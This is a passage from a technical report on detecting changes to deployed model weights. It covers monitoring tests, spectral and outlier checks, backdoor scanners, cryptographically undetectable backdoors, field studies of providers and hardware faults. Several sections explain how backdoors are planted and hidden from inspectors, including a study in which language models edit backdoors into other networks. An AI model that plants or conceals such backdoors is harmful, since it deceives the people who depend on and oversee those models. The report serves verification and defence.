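Suppose each answer is one word, and the reference model outputs "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the other model outputs "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.68, two from the other model with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The score is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. Identical models would score 0 on average, but with only ten answers to each prompt, chance can easily hide a small difference.

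Passing the test is only weak evidence that a model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that a pass doesn't prove that a provider is serving the right model, because the test compares behaviour only on the samples it evaluates.

### Log probability tracking

This method uses a single prompt, the letter "x", and requests one token of output:

1. Send the prompt ten times to each model and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Services that offer this usually return between 5 and 20.
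2. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest log probability in that list, because its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability over the ten answers from each model, and take the mean absolute difference between the two models' averages as the score.
4. Find the p-value by pooling the 20 answers and repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups of ten.

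Suppose a test with only three answers per model gives one token log probabilities of −0.70, −0.71 and −0.72 before a change, and −0.74, −0.75 and −0.76 after it. The averages differ by 0.04. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Three answers per model are too few for strong evidence, even though the two sets don't overlap. With ten answers from each model there are 184,756 divisions, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.00001.

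Chauvin and colleagues also tried longer prompts. Their longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

They batched the test prompts with prompts from real conversations to create realistic noise. They ran the models on one type of GPU, so a service that uses several types would probably have a higher noise floor than their experiment.

### B3IT

B3IT puts the theory of border inputs into practice and needs only the first token of each answer. The procedure has four steps:

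1. Send random prompts, each about one token long, three times each at temperature 0.
2. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token.
3. Choose five of them and send each 50 times to record how often each token appears.
4. To check for a change, send each prompt three more times. Calculate the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies, and average it over the five prompts.

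In the laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each model and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or one for roughly every 50 to 570 requests. Trying each prompt three times takes the fewest requests per border input unless more than three quarters of prompts are border inputs, but it saves less than one request per border input over trying each prompt twice.

In theory, B3IT can raise an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers, but this rule would work poorly with only three new answers. If two tokens tie, three answers from an unchanged model will all be the same a quarter of the time, so a test with five prompts would raise a false alarm 76% of the time.

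Averaging the distances works much better. If nothing has changed, a prompt with an exact two-way tie has an average distance of 0.25. If a change breaks the tie, the model always outputs the same token and the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would have a distance of 0.5 on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests. But if the change breaks only one of the five ties, the expected average rises from 0.25 to 0.30, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

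B3IT also relies on some of the variation that other methods are meant to remove. At temperature 0, a model with batch-invariant software and fixed hardware should output the same token every time, even when two are tied. Step 2 would then find no border inputs, whereas log probability tracking would become more sensitive.

### The smallest changes each test detected

The table gives the original study's results. The AUC is an average over all models and changes, with its 95% confidence interval. The next two columns give the smallest pruned fraction that each test detected with an AUC of at least 0.9.

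| Test | Average AUC | Smallest fraction | Number of weights, if the model has 8 billion | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 1/1,024 or below | 7.8 million or fewer | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 1/16 | 500 million | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1/2 | 4 billion | $146 |

Log probability tracking and benchmark accuracy have similar averages, and their intervals overlap. They differ much more clearly on small changes, where log probability tracking detected a pruned fraction at least 64 times smaller than benchmark accuracy did. It also cost over 2,000 times less.

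A test can have a high average AUC and still fail completely on the smallest changes. One that separated 83% of the altered models perfectly and did no better than chance on the other 17% would also have an average AUC of 0.915.

Chauvin and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.9 for B3IT, at a cost of $2.20 a year. For about the same cost, the best competing text-only test, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.61. It reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. These results aren't directly comparable with the original study's because the models and changes were different.

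The costs aren't comparable either, because B3IT's $2.20 pays for a complete test every hour, while the $0.14 for log probability tracking pays for one request an hour. At that rate, ten new answers take ten hours to collect. Sending all ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

B3IT detected a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, using 15 tokens of output. The study's appendix presents the pruning and noise results only as graphs, without a numerical AUC for the smallest pruned fraction, about 7,600 weights in a model with 8 billion.

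### Why LoRA changes are harder to detect

In the original study, all three tests had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. To explain this, Chauvin and colleagues measured how far the parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved during each kind of training.

| Steps | Distance with LoRA | Distance with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

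LoRA took 256 steps to move the model about as far as full fine-tuning did in one, so the number of steps is a poor way to compare the size of the changes the two methods make.

Their explanation is geometric. Any update to a block of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength, and the length of the update is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. The LoRA adapters in this experiment had rank 8, so they could combine only eight patterns per block, while full fine-tuning could use hundreds. Even the best eight-pattern approximation of a full fine-tuning update is usually shorter than the update itself.

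This can't account for the whole difference, because the blocks in this model have at most 896 patterns, so keeping the eight strongest can shorten an update by a factor of at most √(896/8), or about 11. The LoRA training also changed only the attention layers. LoRA normally starts with one of its two small matrices set to zero, which keeps their product tiny during the first few steps. Starting from zero would explain why the gap between the two methods narrows as training continues.

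### Prompts designed with access to the weights

An owner who has the reference model can use its weights to design more sensitive prompts, as with the image classifiers. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that send large numbers into the last layer, for the same reason that SDBF looks for strong activations. It then picks prompts that produce very different sets of these numbers, so that the prompts respond to different changes. In one experiment, this raised the detection rate with two prompts from 61.6% to 88.2%.

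For each prompt, ESF records the 50 most likely first tokens. It raises an alarm if the deployed model produces any other token.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, look for prompts where the model is nearly certain of its next token but a small change in the weights would make it much less certain. RESF sends each prompt up to 100 times and applies two rules:

- It raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded list appears too early. If such tokens have a total probability of 0.1%, for example, one of them within the first 11 answers triggers the alarm. This would happen by chance about 1% of the time.
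- It raises an alarm if the token frequencies don't fit the recorded probabilities at any plausible temperature. The test raises each recorded probability to a power β, rescales the results to add up to 1, and finds the β that best fits the answers. Lowering the temperature corresponds to raising β, so this alone shouldn't cause an alarm.

Both papers tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of detection rates across the models.

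| Change | ESF, 1 prompt | ESF, 5 prompts | RESF, 1 prompt | RESF, 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 72–100% | 100% | 75–88% | nearly 100% |
| Last three layers only | 46–95% | 100% | 50–73% | nearly 100% |
| LoRA | 56–80% | at least 99.8% | 32–64% | at least 97.8% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 43–66% | at least 99.2% | 38–82% | at least 97.0% |

These changes were much larger than the smallest ones in TinyChange. The ESF experiments trained on 5,000 examples, one at a time, with a learning rate ten times as high. The RESF experiments also included a smaller change, ten steps of fine-tuning on data that included poisoned examples. One prompt detected it 37.65% of the time and five prompts 98.80% of the time.

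The last figure is surprisingly high, because if five randomly chosen prompts each had a 37.65% chance of raising an alarm, at least one would do so only about 91% of the time. RESF's false-alarm rate also fell when it used more prompts, from 1.52% to 0.54% for one model, although extra prompts should give more opportunities for false alarms. So the results for five prompts must depend on some rule other than raising an alarm whenever any one prompt does.

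ESF raised no false alarms when the service chose only among the top 50 tokens, but when it could choose among the top 100, one prompt caused a false alarm 11.2% of the time. Changing the sampling settings can therefore trigger an alarm even when the weights are unchanged.

The prompts are also easy to recognise. ESF's prompts had an average perplexity of over 5 million, compared with about 20 for ordinary text of the same length. Making them more natural lowered their perplexity to 66, but a single prompt then detected only 27.6% of changes, and five prompts detected 93.4%. RESF hides its test tokens among 100 tokens of ordinary text, which lowers the average perplexity from 5,729 to 32.

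### What the results imply for one weight

The smallest pruned fraction in the B3IT study would have to be halved about 13 more times to reach one weight in 8 billion. The theory gives a rough estimate of how many answers log probability tracking would need to detect a change that small. If the weights' effects are independent, pruning 7.8 million random weights shifts a log probability about 2,800 times as much as pruning one typical weight. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so ten answers from each model would become 78 million. At the study's prices, these would cost about $1,250 per model.

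In practice, even 78 million answers might not be enough. The calculation assumes that the noise averages out, but server load changes over the day and could shift the averages by more than changing one weight does. Rounding could also erase the effect of the changed weight.

A change to an unusually important weight would be far easier to detect. Removing Mistral-7B's super weight, for example, made its perplexity infinite, so any of the four tests should detect it. But a single change can also leave ordinary answers almost unchanged, as the one-bit backdoors in image classifiers do. TinyChange doesn't include changes chosen to avoid detection, so its AUCs don't measure how well the tests would find them.

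The prompt also limits which weights a test can check. If a service running Llama 3.1 8B returns the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for one prompt, the logits of those tokens depend on only about 82,000 of the last layer's 525 million weights. Changing any other weight in that layer affects the reported values only through the softmax function, which shifts all 20 equally. If the affected token is very unlikely, this shift is usually too small to detect. A different prompt brings other tokens into the top 20, so a tester looking for a single changed weight would need many prompts and many answers to each.

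## Looking for a change without the original model

A tester with no trusted copy of a model, no hash and no record of its past answers can only check whether a parameter looks wrong, not whether it differs from its approved value. If a single weight has changed to another ordinary value, there is almost nothing for the tester to find. Larger, coordinated changes can leave traces in the weights, and a backdoor can leave traces in the model's behaviour. But cryptographers have shown how to build some networks with backdoors that no efficient inspection can find.

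### One value among billions

The simplest test is to look for outliers, weights unusually far from the rest of their layer. Guo and colleagues give the example of an FP16 weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 32,768, which any range check would catch. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5 and flipping the last fraction bit gives about 0.5005, both of which a range check would miss because they are within the layer's range.

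A cut-off closer to the mean produces many false alarms because a large model has so many weights. Suppose 8 billion weights are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The table gives the number of unaltered weights expected beyond each cut-off.

| Distance from zero | Unaltered weights beyond it |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | about 507,000 |
| 0.10 | about 4,600 |
| 0.12 | about 16 |
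| 0.14 | about 0.02 |

A single weight would have to be at least about 0.14 from zero to be surprising. If a sign flip turned 0.0234 into −0.0234, about 1.9 billion unaltered weights would be further from zero than the altered one. Real models also have more extreme weights than a bell curve predicts. The largest weights in an unaltered Qwen2.5-1.5B have magnitudes of about 1.2, so a cut-off of 0.14 would flag them.

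Layer averages don't help either. If the weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 block are independent, their sum typically varies by about 82 between such blocks. The sign flip changes the sum by only 0.047 and doesn't change the sum of their squares.

### Why many small changes can be easier to find

Suppose someone moves the parameters of this block a Euclidean distance of 0.12. If they change only one weight, originally 0.0234, it becomes −0.0966. About 23 of the block's other weights are further from zero than that, and the block's sum falls by only 0.12. In a 32-bit format, they could instead move the block the same distance by lowering every weight by about 0.00003, but its sum would then fall by about 490, six times its usual variation. A tester who knows that such blocks normally average zero would notice the second change.

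Most coordinated changes don't push every weight the same way, so their effects on the sum cancel. A spectral test can find some of these changes. It splits the block into patterns, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row, and measures each pattern's strength, called its singular value. For a random n × n block whose weights have standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is about 2σ√n, which here is 2.56.

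Adding a pattern of strength s makes the largest singular value stand out only if s exceeds σ√n, which is 1.28 here. The largest singular value is then about s + σ²n/s. With s = 2.56, it is 3.20, well above the normal maximum. If the pattern is spread evenly, each weight moves by only 0.000625, about 3% of a standard deviation, so the change shows in the block's largest singular value but not in any individual weight. Independent random changes of the same size would raise the largest singular value by only about 0.05%.

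A change to one weight is also a pattern, and its strength is the distance the weight moved. The weight would have to move by more than 1.28, or 64 standard deviations, to stand out in the spectrum, and an outlier test would find a much smaller change. Many small changes are easier to find in the spectrum because together they can add up to a large distance while each weight stays within the normal range.

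However, training itself leaves strong patterns in a block, so a tester without the original model has to guess whether a large singular value came from training or from a later change.

### Edited facts

Some methods for editing facts add this kind of pattern. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022) rewrites a fact by adding the product of a column and a row to one block of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, a suitable block has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. The edit's column and row contain only 18,432 numbers in total, but their product can change nearly all of the block's 58.7 million weights. One altered fact can therefore be far easier to detect with a spectral test than one flipped bit, if the added pattern is strong enough to stand out from those that training left.

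A tester can also look for contradictions in the model's answers. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may still recommend combining a visit with a walk along the Seine. But the tester has to guess which facts to ask about. Models also pick up contradictions in ordinary training, so finding one is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the model was edited.

### Scanners for backdoors

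Backdoor scanners often work by trigger inversion, which means searching for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an influential scanner for image classifiers from 2019, works as follows:

1. For each category, find the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images from all the other categories to it.
2. Take the median size of these patterns, and the median distance from that median.
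3. Multiply the second number by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation.
4. Flag any category whose pattern is smaller than the median by more than twice this amount.

Suppose the patterns for ten categories have sizes 95, 97, 98, 99, 101, 102, 104, 105, 110 and 21. The median is 100 and the scaled deviation is about 5.2. The last size is about 15 deviations below the median, which suggests that someone planted a shortcut to that category.

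The search depends on the classifier's behaviour, so the number of changed parameters matters only if it affects that behaviour. In principle, the search could find a one-bit backdoor as easily as one planted by retraining the whole network, if both use a small, fixed trigger. It would not find a weight change that has no trigger.

A trigger can also be more complex, such as a writing style. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The proof covers backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The network learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

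Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, but when the rule was chosen to be cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs full access to the model and inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which someone screening an unfamiliar model would rarely have. The proof also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

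Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the models it flags have one.

### Backdoors written directly into the weights

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026) reports how many parameters language models changed when editing backdoors into other networks. The table gives the results for the most successful editor. In all three cases, the backdoor worked on every test input that contained the trigger.

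| Edited model | Parameters changed | Share of the model | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 6 | under 0.01% | 94.99% → 94.99% |
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 83,407 | 0.75% | 91.96% → 90.53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned to sort news | 119,300 | 0.02% | 94.79% → 94.50% |

Changing fewer parameters did not always make an edit harder to notice. Another editor changed only 29,769 weights in ResNet-18, but accuracy fell to 69.47%, a drop that an ordinary test would reveal.

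Wang and colleagues showed that changing a handful of weights can be enough to put a backdoor in a small network. They leave detection to future work and did not run a scanner on any of the edited models, so their results don't show whether existing scanners would catch such a backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor from every efficient test. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly.

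They compare two training procedures, an honest one and one that also plants a backdoor. A detector A receives a network from one of them and has to decide which. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector that runs in polynomial time satisfies

|P(A flags a backdoored network) − P(A flags an honest one)| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

Here n is a security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side stands for a quantity that eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n, so for large n the detector does almost no better than guessing.

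A detector with query access can only choose inputs and see the outputs, while one with full access also gets every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a detector with full access can still run every query-based test, so undetectability under full access is the stronger guarantee.

| Detector's access | Networks covered | Assumption |
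|---|---|---|
| Queries | any classifier | one-way functions exist |
| Full | cosine networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Full | ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | the planted clique problem is hard |

### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The query-access construction uses a digital signature. The backdoored network treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the attacker encoded in the message. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer.

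Only someone with the secret signing key can produce a valid signature, so a tester's queries never set off the backdoor. Even if the tester could also query the original network, comparing the two networks' answers on billions of inputs would not reveal the difference.

Reading the weights might reveal the backdoor, because the backdoored network has to contain a whole circuit for checking signatures, rather than one altered weight. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this circuit.

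They also show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function and keeps computing it if any single weight changes. No query could detect such a change. The conversion is meant to make a backdoor survive further training, because gradient descent leaves the converted network's weights unchanged.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads every weight

The full-access constructions exploit the random numbers used to set up a network. In the cosine network, the honest procedure draws the first layer's weights from a normal distribution and trains only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is the unit's weight vector and b is a random shift.

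The dishonest procedure draws g from a distribution that looks like the same bell curve but has a secret direction along which the weights bunch at regular intervals. Adding the secret key to an input then moves every unit by about half a cycle. For example, a unit at 0.1 of a cycle outputs 0.81, but at 0.6 it outputs −0.81. All the hidden outputs change sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier reverses its answer.

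The bunching has little effect on the weights' overall spread, so a spectral test doesn't find it. Detecting it is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains one original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use the backdoor too.

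In the ReLU network, the dishonest procedure gives the weights slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves only a few inputs. Adding the key makes the hidden units respond more strongly, which can turn a negative answer into a positive one but not the reverse. Finding the direction is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. The problem is to find a hidden group of points, all connected to each other, in an otherwise random network of points. With a million points, known fast methods can find the group only if it has roughly 1,000 points or more, although an exhaustive search could in principle find a group of a few dozen.

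These proofs do not cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs require a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, while a trained model's weights follow no known formula. This also makes testing harder, because the tester has no exact standard for normal weights.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports extending cryptographic backdoors to convolutional networks and transformers. An earlier method covers arbitrary networks, even when the inspector has full access, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), even the networks without a backdoor in that method must contain scrambled circuits.

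### Whether work in 2026 has weakened the assumptions

AI systems made several advances in cryptography and complexity theory in 2026, but none of the announced results refutes the assumptions behind the theorem.

One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They can't exist if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P = NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Weakening one signature scheme, as Anthropic did with HAWK, does not affect the theorem, since the attacker can use any scheme that remains secure.

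On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the affected systems. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST. An attacker could therefore still build the query-access backdoor from one of the signature schemes in those standards.

The lattice results matter here because the cosine construction depends on lattices. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes cryptography more efficient. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the speed-up applies to structures much larger than those in deployed systems.

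The backdoor theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, and such lattices need not have any such structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. Other findings in Anthropic's work strengthened the theoretical case for them. CIRG also mentions slightly faster classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these attacks again apply to structured lattices.

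None of these results concerns the planted clique problem, whose hardness is still a conjecture. The main evidence for it is that no known fast method can find small hidden groups.

Some backdoors might be impossible to detect even if all of these assumptions failed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes a construction whose guarantee holds against detectors with unlimited computing power, so it does not depend on any problem being hard to solve.

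### Why a trusted hash still works

The detector in the theorem receives one network and has to decide which procedure produced it. A checker with a trusted hash has the easier task of deciding whether two files are the same. If someone replaces an approved network with a backdoored one, at least one stored bit differs, and the hashes will not match. The checker doesn't need to find the backdoor or know that one exists. This also works against the signature-based backdoor, which a tester can't detect by comparing the network's outputs with the original's.

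But the hash has to come from a clean network. In the bank's case, the supplier planted the backdoor during training, so there was never a clean version to hash.

To guard against this, the bank would have to check the training itself. The full-access constructions tamper only with the random numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply those numbers and require a proof that the supplier used them. This works when the client has specified the training procedure and is only buying computing power. It is much harder when the client also relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

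## What monitoring of deployed systems has found

Two field studies of commercial language-model services flagged 45 suspected changes, and a provider's public record confirms only one of them. Companies have reported software faults that degraded a service for weeks, and faulty chips that got calculations wrong without any error message. Neither the studies nor the companies' reports include a confirmed case of a change to just one parameter in a deployed model.

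### Four months of hourly log probabilities

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. They sent each endpoint one request an hour, which costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year.

They had no trusted copies of the models, so they compared each endpoint's latest answers with its earlier ones. Every hour, they calculated the method's usual score between the latest 24 answers and the 24 before those. They flagged a change if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values.

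The rule is strict because the study made many comparisons. Monitoring across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly tests, so a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 3,750 false alarms.

The strict rule also makes the test much less sensitive than it was in the laboratory. A score of 1.0 means a typical token on the list became about 2.7 times more or less likely. In the earlier two-token example, changing one weight shifted the gap between two log probabilities by only 0.01.

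Comparing one day with the next can also miss large changes. Suppose a provider swaps in a cheaper model for the same six busy hours every day. Each 24-hour window contains six hours of the cheaper model, so the averages match and the rule raises no alarm. The rule could detect the swap only on the first day, when the averages would move by a quarter of the full difference between the two models.

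The study flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Changes flagged | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
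| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because the study monitored more of them. Assuming the Azure, OpenAI and xAI endpoints all served closed models, open models made up about 74% of the monitoring time. But they also changed more often, about 1.1 times per endpoint per year compared with 0.3 for closed models. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the 37 changes may come from 35 separate events.

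Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier alarms in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

OpenAI's models may have changed even though monitoring detected no changes. Even for changes large enough to trigger the alarm, finding none in 6.9 years of monitoring is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. This makes each test that needs only one token more expensive on OpenRouter.

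### Three weeks of tied answers

B3IT can also monitor services that don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints for prompts with tied first tokens and found at least one such prompt on 53. After recording a baseline as in the laboratory tests, they sent each prompt three times a day for 23 days.

Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, plus less than half a cent for the initial search. At those prices, the whole run of daily checks on 53 endpoints cost about 30 cents.

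The rule raised an alarm only if the average distance from the baseline stayed below 0.5, the value expected when a two-way tie breaks, for at least four days and then stayed above 0.5 for at least four days. It therefore could not detect changes that lasted less than four days or that occurred in the first or last four days of the study.

Eight endpoints met this condition, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the first study, but the count is small and the two studies covered different endpoints.

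One of the eight detections matches a public record. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. This is the only confirmed detection, and the whole model was replaced, so it doesn't show how small a change B3IT can find in practice.

Two more alarms involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the other two providers may have done the same.

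### Why the cause usually remains unknown

Only the providers know when their systems changed. Without that information, nobody can calculate how many of the 45 alarms were false or how many changes the monitors missed. Providers could settle both questions by publishing the date and nature of every change.

An alarm can be caused by a real change that has nothing to do with the parameters. On a Chutes endpoint serving the 8-billion-parameter model DeepHermes 3, the probabilities stayed the same but were assigned to different tokens. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens and back. Most alarms give no such clue about whether the change was in the weights, a hidden prompt or a kernel (the low-level program that does the calculations on the chip).

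The parameters a service is supposed to have may be unclear, because providers can truthfully name the same model and still use different parameter values. In the endpoint list that Chauvin and colleagues used, DeepInfra offered DeepSeek-V3.2 in a 4-bit floating-point format, while Atlas Cloud and Chutes offered it in an 8-bit one.

Such differences make it harder to use one provider as the reference for another. Ties carry over between providers, but far from reliably. Finding a tie at one provider multiplied the odds of finding it at another by 2.4 when the endpoints served the same model, and by 1.07 when they served different models.

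### Faults outside the weights

A service can also degrade badly while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
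| Engineers misconfigured some chips | 25 August | occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | 25 August | the most likely token sometimes disappeared | 4 September, and 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users' complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

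The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. The model calculated its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler moved some steps to FP32 to save time, so different parts of the program could get different results for which token was most likely. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in August, they exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. That method's failures depended on the batch size, and the symptoms could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

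A hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout the second and third faults, because nothing in the account suggests that either altered the weights. A hash of the software would probably have matched too, since the faulty versions were the ones Anthropic had meant to deploy.

The routing fault is less clear, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the long-prompt servers held the same weights as the others. Even if the weights differed, each server's weights could have matched the hash approved for that server. Catching the fault would have required a check that linked each request to the weights that were supposed to answer it.

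An outside monitor could easily have missed the routing fault too. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a tester sending one query an hour would have had only about an 18% chance of reaching one of them in a day.

Anthropic described a similar episode in April 2026, affecting its programming tool, Claude Code. Engineers began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems through internal use or evaluations. One cause was a system-prompt instruction to give shorter answers, in place from 16 to 20 April, which made the models worse at coding. Again, this change would not have affected a hash of the weights.

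### Memory errors and faulty chips

Operators of large GPU fleets publish detailed counts of hardware faults, though mostly from training. Memory errors are the easiest to notice because error-correcting memory reports many of them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 848 GPUs in an academic supercomputer over 855 days. The memory repaired single flipped bits without logging them. It reported 32 double-bit errors, about one for every 62 years of GPU time, and most came from a few GPUs during the system's testing phase.

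An error report helps only if someone acts on it. In May 2022, a memory error on one GPU persisted for 17 days and produced over a million log entries, because no monitoring was in place to prompt a reset.

Hardware faults are frequent in large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is roughly one such problem every four hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one hardware failure every 2.78 hours at Meta, but this figure appears to count all 466 interruptions in that run, including the planned ones. In a later run on about 32,000 GPUs, GPU memory was the most common cause of interruptions, accounting for 155 of them (22.9%), according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*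 (2026).

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than an interrupted job, because the chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The weights in the chip's memory may be intact, but during training the wrong result can enter an update that changes every copy of the weights. If the developer hashes the model only when training ends, the corrupted values become part of the approved reference.

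Operators have noticed silent corruption in several ways:

- The run on 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from numerical problems, including silent corruption. Engineers noticed them through "not a number" errors or the model's evaluation results, and traced them to seven machines. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days.
- ByteDance recorded 148 incidents with "not a number" values in three months. Bad data and programming errors can also cause these, so the count is not a count of faulty chips. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool had a recall of only 70%, meaning that it missed about three faults in ten. In one case, they needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the faulty GPUs.
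- Google repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that engineers repeated about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption. This works out at about one step in 6,700, not counting any corrupted steps that looked normal.
- Meta (2025) estimates that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for older kinds of accidental bit flip. Its most thorough tests take 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines. Shorter tests that run alongside normal work cover them within days, and another program looks for suspicious patterns in software errors.

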